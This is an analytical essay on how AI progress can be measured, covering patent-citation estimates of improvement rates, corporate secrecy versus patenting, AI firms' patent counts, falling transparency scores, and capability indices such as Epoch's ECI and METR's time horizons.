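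The formula is much better at separating slow technologies from fast ones than at ranking the fast ones. Among the nine most central technologies, the correlation between centrality and the log of the improvement rate is only about 0.1. Nine points with a narrow spread would correlate weakly even if the formula were sound, but they don't support using it to compare one area of software with another.

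Benson and Magee (2015) claimed in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* that an earlier version of the method would work for more than ten years into the future. Later tests using patent data up to each year suggest that a domain's centrality settles early. However, each technology has only one measured rate, fitted to its whole record or to the part after 1976, so the tests show that early patents can be used to estimate a technology's long-run average rate. That estimate is a forecast only if the rate stays the same.

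### Results for 1,757 domains

The average estimated improvement rate in the 2020 preprint was 19 percent a year, a doubling time of about 3.6 years. More than 80 percent of the domains had estimated rates below 25 percent. The slowest, at 2 percent, was mechanical skin treatment for removing hair and wrinkles. The 20 fastest were all related to software, with estimates from 142 percent to 228.8 percent. The version published in 2021 has slightly different figures. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives a top rate of 216 percent, for systems that exchange information dynamically over several channels, and a predicted rate of 42 percent for chips, compared with 36.5 percent in the preprint.

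Singh and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of patents in a domain and its improvement rate. This may be the study's most important result for anyone who uses patent counts to measure AI progress. For example, among the measured technologies, wind power has about 2,500 patents and MRI about 1,800, but MRI has improved about five times as fast. Wind patents are mostly peripheral in the citation network, while MRI patents are fairly central.

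### What the method gives for AI

The old US patent classification had a class for artificial intelligence, number 706, but the tables in the 2020 study give no rate for it. The 20 fastest domains all have estimated rates of at least 142 percent, and none of them uses class 706, so any domain built on that class must have received a lower estimate. The exact figure is hard to look up because the files listed in *Dataset for article- Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2021) are open only to people who request access for academic purposes. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the method. MIT News reports that they founded a company, TechNext, to develop it and applied for a patent on it.

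The study estimates an improvement rate of 182.3 percent, or about sixfold growth a year, for the domain that combines class 715 with G06N, the international class for neural networks and similar models. This domain covers user interfaces and document systems that use such models, so it is a small and rather unusual part of AI.

Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024) later applied the method directly to AI in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*. They used keywords and classification codes to find 19,978 AI patents among US patents granted up to September 2020, and recomputed centrality for the whole network. Because so many AI patents were new, the researchers used the centrality of the patents each one cited, which is available as soon as a patent is granted. They grouped the AI patents by technique and by application, and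 a patent could belong to several groups.

They estimated that AI as a whole was improving faster than every one of the 30 measured technologies except optical telecommunications. This puts AI's K between 0.50 and 0.65, with a doubling time of 13 to 17 months. Among applications, natural language generation came first with a K of 1.96, followed by predictive analytics at 1.38 and dialogue systems at 1.2. Robotics scored 0.59 and computer vision 0.47. Among techniques, rule-based machine learning came first at 0.92. It learns many local rules from the data instead of one overall model. Neural networks and deep learning were below average.

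The ranking of applications looks good in hindsight. It put text generation well ahead of everything else, using only patents granted more than two years before ChatGPT. But the study appeared in 2024, when everyone already knew text generation was ahead, so the ranking wasn't a forecast published in advance.

The ranking of techniques looks much worse. Deep learning received a low rate, but it has produced most of the advances in AI since 2020, while rule-based machine learning has contributed little to the frontier. Rezazadegan and colleagues took the low rate seriously and concluded that deep learning's progress could hit a bottleneck in computing power. They cited an estimate that improving a deep-learning model's performance k-fold takes about k⁹ times the compute in practice, or about 512 times as much for a twofold improvement. They also point out that their rate describes the technique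 alone, and that its uses in language and vision count under those applications. Even so, an investor who followed both rankings would have backed text generation and avoided deep learning, the technique that made it work.

### Comparing the estimates with a measured AI rate

Estimates of algorithmic progress, the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, can be put on the same scale. A common estimate for language models is that this compute falls by a factor of three each year, which gives K = ln 3, or 1.10, and a doubling time of 7.6 months. This K is about twice the patent-based estimate for AI as a whole and a little more than half the estimates for text generation and for the domain built on G06N.

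This is not confirmation, because the patent-based estimates differ from each other by a factor of three or more and the measured rate happens to fall between them. The quantities also have different meanings. The threefold annual gain describes how efficiently developers use compute and excludes better chips and bigger budgets. These rates add, so if the price of compute also fell by 30 percent a year (a K of about 0.36), the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance would fall at a K of 1.46. Measuring capability instead of cost would give yet another number, and a benchmark score can't keep growing exponentially because it stops at 100 percent.

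The patent-based K has no stated unit for AI, whereas for a combustion engine it refers to watts per kilogram. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent measure for AI, and Rezazadegan and colleagues list accuracy, speed, energy use, bias and the ability to explain a result among the things a good one would have to cover. They present their estimates as a substitute for such a measure, which leaves no straightforward way to check whether the estimates are wrong. They support their results by explaining why each area should improve quickly or slowly, for example that robotics is slow because it involves physical parts. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the estimates and don't test them.

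### Can the method be trusted for AI?

Defenders of the method can reasonably answer the usual complaint about secrecy at AI companies by pointing out that centrality measures a domain's structure rather than its volume. If companies patented a smaller share of their AI inventions, the count would fall, but the average centrality of the remaining patents could stay about the same. The normalisation also removes many differences in citing habits between fields and years. There is also a causal explanation for the link between centrality and improvement. A technology improves quickly when it can use advances in many other fields, and a domain that lies on many citation paths probably does. This explanation could fit AI rather well, since AI draws on advances in chips, statistics and software.

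The estimated rate is reliable only if the patents that companies file are similar to the inventions they don't patent. If a company patents its product features but keeps its training methods secret, and most later work depends on those methods, the sample will consist mainly of peripheral patents. The network also contains only citations from one patent to another. If patent A inspires a secret technique that leads to patent B, no path connects A with B. The same happens when a hundred patents all build on one unpatented research paper. Rezazadegan and colleagues give backpropagation, the basic procedure for training neural networks, as an example of an unpatented breakthrough, and mention that companies release many important tools as open-source software. They conclude that their results apply mainly to industrial, patented AI.

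Patent volume can also affect the estimate indirectly, because every patent counts equally in a domain's average centrality. Suppose a technique has 1,000 core patents with an average centrality of 0.8, which gives a K of 1.0 before the correction. If other companies then add 1,000 patents on minor uses, with an average of 0.5, the combined average falls to 0.65 and K to 0.39, although the core technique is improving as fast as before. A technique can therefore appear to improve slowly just because it is useful enough to attract thousands of routine applications. Something like this may explain the result for deep learning. Rezazadegan and colleagues found many more patents for it than for rule-based machine learning, but a smaller share with high centrality. Misclassifying unrelated, peripheral inventions as AI patents has a similar effect.

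Hybrid corn is a useful test because its patents list the yields of the seeds they protect and US states test the seeds in the field. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) found that yields had improved by 1.2 to 2.4 percent a year, depending on the data. Patents filed before 2008 gave a predicted rate of 1.5 percent, which matched well. When later patents were included, the prediction no longer agreed with the field tests, which Barry and colleagues attribute to a change in how companies patented seeds from 2008 onward. So a change in patenting practice was enough to spoil the estimate even for a slow, well-documented technology. Patenting in AI has probably changed much more, with a rush of filings after ChatGPT and some leading developers filing very little.

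The estimates also describe AI before the transformer. The 1,757 domains use patents granted up to 2015, and measuring centrality three years after filing leaves out anything filed after about 2012. Updating the estimates is difficult because the public database that the researchers used stopped reporting the old US classes in 2015, so newer patents can't be sorted into the same domains. Rezazadegan and colleagues extended the data to 2020 for AI alone, but even those patents predate the generative-AI boom. Any update would also have to wait for newer patents to be cited, and Mariani and colleagues find that patents collect citations much more slowly than scientific papers do.

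None of the 30 technologies used to fit the formula is software. Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over long periods, and gave this as a reason for using patents. The reason is fair, because a forecast is most useful where no measurements exist. But the lack of measurements also means that the formula has never been tested on software, which has the fastest estimated improvement rates in the study.

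The assumption of a constant rate is harder to defend for AI than for most technologies. Exponential curves fit the 30 measured records well, explaining more than 90 percent of the variation in most of them, but most of these records cover decades of fairly steady engineering. AI has gone through several changes of technique in that time, and its recent gains in capability have depended heavily on spending on training compute. Rezazadegan and colleagues hold that a technology's rate is intrinsic to it, so extra spending doesn't speed up a slow one. This may be true of wind turbines, but in AI bigger training budgets do raise capability, and the patent network doesn't reflect their effect. If those budgets stop growing, improvement may slow sharply while the estimated K stays the same.

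A better test would refit the formula after adding AI tasks with long performance records, such as speech recognition, machine translation or chess. Rezazadegan and colleagues suggest comparing their estimates with measured gains in accuracy and energy use, and adding citations between research papers to the network. Paper citations would restore some of the links that run through published work, but would not capture techniques that companies keep secret.

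## How much invention firms keep secret

Critics of patent data argue that it leaves out the techniques that matter most at the AI frontier, such as how a developer selects training data or tunes a finished model. Researchers testing this claim can't directly count what companies hide, so they ask managers how their firms protect inventions, check whether known inventions were patented, and study how patenting changes when the law makes secrecy safer.

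### What managers report

For a long time, economists studying how firms capture the value of their innovations relied mainly on two surveys of research managers at US companies, one from Yale (published in 1987) and one from Carnegie Mellon (published in 2000). In *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability*, Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025) studied the same question with US Census Bureau data for 2008 to 2015. The bureau's survey sampled more than 40,000 businesses a year, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent all US businesses with at least five employees, except farms and foreign-owned firms.

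Only 1.4 percent of these businesses obtained a patent within two years of being surveyed, but they did 87 percent of all private research and development. Patent data therefore include the firms that do most of the research, but can miss most of their inventions, because a firm needs only one patent to be counted in this group. If a laboratory makes 1,000 inventions and patents ten of them, its whole research budget counts towards the 87 percent, while 990 of its inventions are missing from the patent record.

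The survey also asked firms how important each kind of protection was. Five percent of businesses rated patents as somewhat or very important, compared with 14 percent for trade secrets. Mezzanotti and Simcoe describe this ranking as broadly consistent with the two older surveys. Both percentages are low because only about 6 percent of US businesses do any research. In the unweighted sample, where about half the firms do research, the figures are 35 percent for patents and 52 percent for trade secrets.

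The gap is especially wide in information technology, where 38 percent of firms valued trade secrets and 15 percent valued patents. In life sciences, the figures were 63 and 53 percent. But the information technology group includes telephone companies and consultancies as well as software publishers.

Firms that valued one way of protecting inventions also tended to value the others. So a large patent portfolio doesn't show that a company is open about its methods. A company like Google may patent many inventions and also keep many secret.

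These ratings have no unit, so if 38 percent of firms value secrecy, that doesn't mean firms keep 38 percent of their inventions secret. Mezzanotti and Simcoe confirmed that firms that rated patents highly obtained more of them, but they had no records to check the secrecy ratings in the same way. The census survey also left out lead time, the advantage of reaching the market first, which the Carnegie Mellon survey had included. Lead time may matter a lot in AI, where a technique can be out of date before the patent office has examined the application.

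### What share of inventions firms patent

To turn a patent count into an estimate of invention, an analyst needs the propensity to patent. The review by de Rassenfosse collects the best-known estimates, which vary greatly, but gives none of its own.

| Inventions studied | Source of the estimate | Share patented |
|---|---|---|
| Innovations at London's 1851 Crystal Palace exhibition | Exhibition data | 1 in 9 |
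| Innovations at Philadelphia's 1876 exposition | Exhibition data | 1 in 8 |
| Patentable inventions of 100 US manufacturers, early 1980s | Survey | 50% (primary metals) to 86% (machinery) |
| Innovations of 1,478 US manufacturing laboratories, early 1990s | Survey (Carnegie Mellon) | 49% of products, 31% of processes |
| Innovations of 604 large European industrial firms, early 1990s | Survey | 36% of products, 25% of processes |
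| 2,800 winners of the "R&D 100" award, 1977 to 2004 | Award records | 10% |

An analyst who found 1,000 patents would infer about 1,160 inventions from the highest figure and 10,000 from the lowest. Part of the difference comes from what each study counts as an invention. The survey of 100 manufacturers asked only about patentable inventions, while an exhibition or a prize list can include things that no patent office would accept. A researcher who starts from a list of products can also miss a patent that describes the same invention in different words. According to Clancy's *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, studies of prize competitions usually find patents for 10 to 30 percent of inventions, but one Japanese study found them for nearly all the winners.

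According to the abstract of the review's latest version, only a small fraction of patentable inventions receive patents. This fits the evidence from exhibitions and awards but is hard to reconcile with the surveys, in which firms patented between a third and most of their new products. It is more certain that the propensity to patent varies by industry and type of invention. European drug companies, for example, sought patents on close to 80 percent of their new products, more than twice the average for all industries in that survey.

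None of these studies measured AI developers, so the propensities in the table may not hold for OpenAI. An invention without a patent also isn't necessarily secret, because the owner may have published it or the law may exclude it from patenting. The transformer's many unpatented refinements, for example, could be secret, published or unpatentable, and what rivals know about them depends on which.

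Firms patented a smaller share of their processes than of their products in both surveys that asked about the two separately. According to de Rassenfosse, this is because a competitor can buy a product and take it apart, but usually can't watch a process that takes place behind closed doors.

### A natural experiment with secrecy law

Surveys depend on managers' estimates of their own behaviour. Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, instead studied what happened to patents when US states strengthened their trade-secret laws. Most states adopted a model law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, at different times from 1981 onward. When Virginia adopted it, for example, information no longer had to be in use to qualify as a trade secret, and the multiplier for punitive damages rose from 0.5 to 2. Anecdotal evidence suggests that legislatures often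 acted for "whimsical" reasons, and the timing seems to have had little to do with local invention, so researchers can use the states that had not yet changed their laws as a comparison group.

The economist Ivan Png had scored the strength of each state's law from 0 to 1 for every year from 1976 to 2008. Adopting the Act raised a state's score by 0.42 on average. Ganglmair and Reimers matched these scores to about 1.45 million patents whose US inventors and owners were all in the same state. They counted a patent as a process patent if at least one of its independent claims, the claims that stand on their own, covered a process. Their main equation was

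ln(patents) = β × protection + class–state effect + class–year effect + error

They estimated the regression separately for process and product patents. The class–state effect removes lasting differences between states within a technology class, such as California's strength in electronics. The class–year effect removes national trends in each class. The coefficient β measures how patenting changed within a state and technology class when the law became stronger, compared with the same class in other states.

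For process patents, β was −0.127. Raising the index from 0 to 1 would reduce their number by 11.9 percent, since e^(−0.127) is 0.881. For product patents the fall was 1.4 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average state's change in law moved the index by less than half a point, so it reduced process patents by about 5 percent. A model designed for small counts gave larger falls, about 23 percent for processes and 7.5 percent for products. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but in both models it was much larger for processes than for products.

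Ganglmair and Reimers could not observe the inventions that firms kept secret, so in principle the firms might have stopped inventing new processes instead. Secrecy is the more likely explanation, because Png had found that stronger protection led firms to spend more on research. Patenting also showed no systematic change just before states adopted the Act and declined steadily afterwards, as expected if the law caused the decline.

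The results matter for AI because training methods are processes. Someone using a chatbot sees its answers but not the mix of training data, the order of the training stages or the experiments that failed. If a developer patents a training method, competitors can read the patent, and the developer may have no way to tell whether they are using the method in their own data centres. Ganglmair and Reimers give this difficulty as one reason why patents on hidden processes are less attractive. An interface or a document-editing feature is much easier to spot in a rival's product. We should therefore expect patents to cover more of what AI companies sell than of how they train their models.

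Visibility can also change over time. Ganglmair and Reimers cite earlier research showing that chemical inventors turned from secrecy to patents after the periodic table made it easier to work out what a compound contained. If outsiders became better at inferring training methods from a model's behaviour, AI companies might patent more of those methods without inventing more.

The experiment is hard to apply to AI, however, because the effect came almost entirely from discrete technologies, such as chemicals and drugs, where firms tend to choose either a patent or secrecy. In complex technologies, such as semiconductors and telecommunications, firms often combine patents with secrets, and stronger secrecy law had no significant effect on the share of patents that covered processes. An AI system looks more like a complex technology because it has many parts that can be protected separately.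 The theory that less visible inventions are better kept secret still applies to training methods, but the 11.9 percent figure probably doesn't.

### When more invention produces fewer patents

US patent applications in all fields recently fell by 9 percent from their record high in 2024, according to the *IFI spring newsletter 2026* (2026) from IFI CLAIMS, a company that sells patent data. *Measuring Innovation with Patents when Patenting is Strategic* (Lee, 2017) uses a model to show how the number of applications could fall even while invention increased.

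In the model, a firm first decides how much effort, e, to put into creating a product, which succeeds with probability φ(e). The product has many components. For each one, the firm can pay for a patent, pay to keep it secret, or leave it unprotected. A rival can read the patents but must discover all the secrets before it can enter the market. If it does enter, it owes the firm damages that increase with the number of patents. The expected number of patents is

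expected patents = φ(e) × n

where n is the number of components the firm patents if it succeeds. This resembles the count identity, but here the same firm chooses both quantities, so one change in its circumstances can push them in opposite directions. Lee calls the change in φ(e) the innovation effect and the change in n the protection effect. When the two have opposite signs and the protection effect is larger, patent counts move in the wrong direction.

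Suppose a firm creates ten products a year and patents five components of each, with values of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. It has 50 patents with an average value of 3. If secrecy then becomes cheaper, innovation becomes more profitable and the firm creates 15 products, but it patents only the two most valuable components of each and keeps more components secret. It now has 30 patents with an average value of 4.5. Invention has risen by half, while the patent count has fallen by 40 percent. Although the average value of the patents has risen, their total value has fallen from 150 to 135, so weighting each patent by its quality would still wrongly suggest that invention had declined.

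Keeping inventions secret plausibly takes little effort in AI. A developer that runs a model on its own servers already keeps the weights and the training method from customers, whereas a manufacturer has to give customers the machine itself.

Competition can produce the same mismatch. In Lee's model, when a rival's entry would destroy only a modest share of a firm's profits, an increase in that share makes the firm invent less and patent more to defend itself. Beyond some point, the firm buys enough patents to keep the rival out. If entry then becomes more destructive, the rival has less to gain from it and fewer patents are enough to deter it, so the firm saves money and invents more. As competitive pressure grows, invention and average quality therefore fall and then rise, while the number of patents per product rises and then falls.

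However, average patent quality can rise while invention falls. If the patent office raised its fees, firms would drop their weakest patents and average quality would rise, but innovation would become less profitable and firms would do less of it. In that case the simple patent count would correctly fall with invention. An analyst therefore has to know why patenting changed before choosing a measure, and in AI several causes probably operate at once.

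Lee also did not test the model on data. It assumes that the components hardest to hide also have the most valuable patents. That assumption may fail for an AI developer whose best technique is a training method that outsiders can't see. The average quality of its patents would then describe only its visible inventions. "Quality" in the model means a patent's value in court, which analysts usually approximate with citations, which take years to accumulate.

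### What the leading AI developers file

IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* (2026) compares AI patent filings by company for 2025. Samsung had 682 US applications, Google 671, Microsoft 585, OpenAI 27 and Anthropic seven. Worldwide, Samsung had 2,162, Google 1,672, OpenAI 35 and Anthropic eight. IFI CLAIMS found no patents for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and none related to DeepSeek's technology. Musk has said that "patents are for the weak", and IFI CLAIMS notes that he has long preferred open source and trade secrets.

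Patent counts are a poor measure of progress at the frontier. Google has about 48 times as many patents as OpenAI, and Samsung has more than either. Some of the gap reflects the range of products the companies make, since Samsung puts AI into phones, televisions and appliances. But Google competes directly with OpenAI in language models, so a 48-fold difference must come largely from how the two companies protect their work.

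Reports of zero patents should be read with more caution. An earlier edition, IFI CLAIMS's *Tracking the evolution of AI with patents*, found a DeepSeek application for a way of building a training data set, filed in China in March 2024 jointly with several related companies. The search also found 26 patents belonging to those partners. IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* reports that DeepSeek has no patents or applications anywhere, which is incompatible with the 2024 application. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* reports only that DeepSeek and xAI filed for no AI patents in 2025, which is compatible with it. A search by company name can easily miss inventions held by an affiliate. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so a lack of patents doesn't by itself show that it relies on secrecy.

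OpenAI's patents fit the theory about visible inventions. Its filings fall mostly under language technologies, including translation and the analysis of words in a text. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, an August 2024 post on the intellectual-property law blog The IPKat, examined the patents OpenAI had obtained by then. They covered uses of language models, such as writing and editing text, producing images and code, and connecting a model to other software. One claim describes a system that generates text from a prompt and instructions and revises it after further instructions, using a model tuned on labelled or demonstration data. The patents described the models' architecture and training only in broad terms. A competitor could learn from them what OpenAI wanted to protect, but probably not how to train a model as good as OpenAI's.

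The leading developers do apply to patent some training methods. One of Anthropic's 2025 filings covers training agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to automate work. But one application doesn't show how many other methods they keep secret.

OpenAI has also pledged to use its patents only defensively, as long as nobody threatens or brings a claim against it. A company with that aim needs patents that would be useful against a likely opponent, and it has no reason to patent a representative sample of its research.

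### Are the missing patents just late?

The IPKat took the opposite view of OpenAI, arguing that its reputation for secrecy was years out of date. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two years earlier, so the 18-month publication delay would still have hidden much of its patenting. Nine of its eleven published US filings had already led to grants, some within nine or ten months, when the process often takes three to five years. To get a patent that quickly, a company may give up the extra time it could gain by relying on an earlier filing. The IPKat inferred that OpenAI wanted to be able to enforce its patents, or at least use them in negotiations.

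Later counts support part of this argument. IFI CLAIMS found fewer than five OpenAI patents in its first search, 39 in the next edition and 35 in the 2026 edition. If publication delay had been hiding a large portfolio, one would expect the count to have kept rising sharply. The small drop from 39 to 35 doesn't mean much, because the editions used different search terms and periods. But two years after the IPKat's post, OpenAI's known filings were still only about 2 percent of Google's.

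The delay remains a problem for the 2025 figures. IFI CLAIMS describes them as applications filed in 2025, but it published them in mid-2026, when most applications first filed that year would still have been unpublished. It doesn't say whether the figures instead count applications published in 2025, most of which would have been filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024, or include only the 2025 filings that were already public. In either case, a recent rush of filings by OpenAI or Anthropic could be missing. The figures also leave out US applications whose owners asked the patent office not to publish them.

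The publication delay affects every company, though, so Google's latest applications are also missing. Delay could explain the gap between Google and OpenAI only if OpenAI had filed an enormous number of applications in the past 18 months and few before then. OpenAI's fast-tracked applications make this less likely, because a patent becomes public as soon as the office grants it, even before 18 months have passed.

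### Falling disclosure outside the patent system

Developers can also publish their methods in papers and technical reports. The Foundation Model Transparency Index tracks how much they disclose about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Researchers at Stanford and several other US universities score each company on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the average of 37 in the first edition in 2023.

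Thirty-four of the indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as training data, computing power, energy and code. Thirty concern the model itself, including its architecture, abilities, risks and release. The other 36 concern its use after release, including the number of users and the company's policy on whistleblowers.

The scores of 58 and 40 are not directly comparable because the index changed between 2024 and 2025. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, but for 2025 the team rewrote many of them, added topics such as how companies acquire data and monitor their models after release, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. In 2023 the team searched for public information itself. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, which led them to reveal new information on an average of 16.6 indicators and accounts for much of that year's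 rise. In 2025, six of the 13 companies did not prepare reports, which may explain some of the fall, and the team collected their information by hand.

Newcomers with low scores don't account for the whole decline. Scores also fell at companies that had been in the index the year before, by 37 points for Mistral, 29 for Meta, 14 for OpenAI, 6 for Google, 5 for Anthropic and 2 for Amazon. The smaller falls could easily come from the new criteria. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret because the company was one of the six that submitted no report in 2025. Meta did submit a report and its score still halved, which makes a real reduction in openness more likely.

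The clearest evidence of secrecy is information that a company once published and later withheld. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of the three, yet still had one of the highest scores for transparency. Across the industry, Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model.

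Missing compute figures are especially a problem for measuring progress. If a new model scores higher and its developer doesn't disclose the training compute, outsiders have to estimate whether the gain came from better techniques or a larger training run.

However, the total score is a poor measure of technical secrecy. A company can gain points by describing its rewards for reporting security flaws or by naming its largest government customers, but neither disclosure reveals how it trains models. The indicators on compute and training methods are more relevant, and Wan and colleagues kept them largely the same between editions. An analyst interested in secrecy would do better to compare the answers on those indicators company by company than to use the average.

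The index also shows that patents, open weights and disclosure don't always go together. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and had 460 US AI patent applications in IFI CLAIMS's count for 2025. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release model weights but averaged only 30. xAI had no patents that IFI CLAIMS could find and scored 14, tying for last with the image-generation company Midjourney, so in its case a lack of patents does seem to go with a general lack of disclosure.

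### Lawsuits and company filings as signs of secrecy

Lawsuits over trade secrets leave dates and names in public records, so it is tempting to count them as a measure of secrecy. But a successful secret produces no lawsuit. A case normally arises only if someone appears to have taken the information improperly and the owner finds out and decides to sue:

lawsuits = secrets × share taken × share detected × share that owners sue over

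If a group of companies has 1,000 secrets, rivals take 2 percent of them, and the owners detect half of the thefts and sue over half of those they detect, there will be five lawsuits. If more employees start moving between competitors and the share taken doubles, there will be ten lawsuits, even though the number of secrets is the same. If the companies improve their security instead, lawsuits will fall even as secrecy becomes more effective.

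Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, sued Uber, claiming that a former Waymo employee had secretly downloaded data on a key technology before leaving to found a company that Uber later bought. The companies settled in February 2018, five days into the trial. The case shows that Waymo considered the information valuable, but not how many other secrets either company had.

Changes in the law also affect the number of cases. Ganglmair and Reimers cite a legal study that attributes part of the long rise in trade-secret lawsuits to states adopting the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, mainly because the Act made more companies aware that they could use secrecy. Secrecy may have increased along with lawsuits, but some of the new cases could have come from companies that already kept their methods secret and only then learned that they could sue.

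Counting mentions of trade secrets in annual reports and other documents for investors has different problems. Lawyers often repeat the same warnings about losing trade secrets each year, and the number of mentions can change even if the company's research doesn't. Private companies usually don't publish such documents, so these counts have left out OpenAI and Anthropic. When IFI CLAIMS published its 2026 figures, it expected both companies to go public soon. Their prospectuses may describe secrecy as important to the business, but they couldn't include enough detail to measure the secrets without disclosing them.

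## Measuring capability directly, and the models not yet released

Analysts who can't see a company's techniques can still test its models. If this year's model writes better software than last year's, capability has risen, whether the developer patented the cause, kept it secret or doesn't fully understand it. Estimates of both models' training compute then give some idea of how much of the gain came from using more compute.

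Each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, so one isn't enough to measure capability. Two weak models can both score 0 percent on a hard mathematics test even if one is much better than the other, and an easy test can't separate the strongest models. Two well-known measures try to address this problem. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model usually fails at it.

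### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI runs the index independently and publishes the code. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability, C, and on the benchmark's difficulty, D, and slope, α:

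score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope is steep if the tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

The researchers know only the scores, so a program searches for the values of C, D and α that come closest to reproducing all the scores at once, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models that didn't take the same tests can still be compared through models that took several. If model A beats model B on one test, and B beats C on another, the fit can place A above C.

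The researchers set the scale's zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, a fairly easy language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The zero point is arbitrary because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that they would score 83 and 93 percent on WinoGrande, and 6 and 33 percent on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 percentage points on one test and 27 on the other, so averaging raw percentages across benchmarks would be misleading.

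Epoch AI scales the published index so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It warns that the scores mean nothing on their own, but a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper slope means faster progress.

The biggest simplification is reducing capability to one number. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also has the record score on mathematics, 170. But on software engineering it scores 164, against 167 for Fable 5.1, so which company leads depends on the kind of work. Ho and colleagues had found a similar pattern in older models. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did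 the reverse.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise a model for certain benchmarks, which makes it look more capable than it is. Developers can also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI reduces the bias from selective publication by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It gives no general score to a model with fewer than four benchmark results.

### How METR fits a time horizon

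METR's measure has a unit that people can understand without knowing any of the benchmarks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then has the AI model attempt each task six times and fits a curve of this form:

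probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a four-hour 50 percent horizon and a β of 0.6 should complete 77 percent of one-hour tasks and 23 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, would be only about 48 minutes.

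The four hours in a four-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with this horizon may not be able to do half of an experienced employee's four-hour tasks, because METR's contractors lack an employee's background knowledge. METR thinks its human times are probably too long for this reason. Its tasks are also tidier than most real work, since a program has to be able to score the result.

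Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes from these problems that the measure reveals "almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He also criticises the human sample as small and biased. His objections are stronger against the length of the horizon than against its growth rate. If contractors took twice as long as employees on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the bias were larger for long tasks than for short ones. This is possible, because background knowledge probably matters more in a long project. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons there are very different.

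The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts time horizons from their capability scores, using about 60 percent of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. It explained 85 percent of the variation:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives about three hours for GPT-5. The agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because newer models do better on almost every test, and any two measures that rise over time will correlate.

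### Where the two trends stand

The best public ECI score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's trend data from September 2026. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, with data to December 2025, gave about 15. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166, which is also a rise of about 15 points a year.

Scores for single models are much less certain. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. That interval is more than 10 points wide, equivalent to about eight months of progress at the recent rate. One surprising release is therefore weak evidence of whether the trend has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* instead compares several shapes fitted to the whole record, including a straight line, a line with a break in it and an exponential curve.

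METR's trend looks steeper because it measures doublings. In January 2026, METR (2026) updated its task suite and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March it corrected an error that had inflated some recent values by as much as a fifth. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80 percent horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon, so a gain of 14 to 15 points a year would imply a similar rate, about one doubling every four months.

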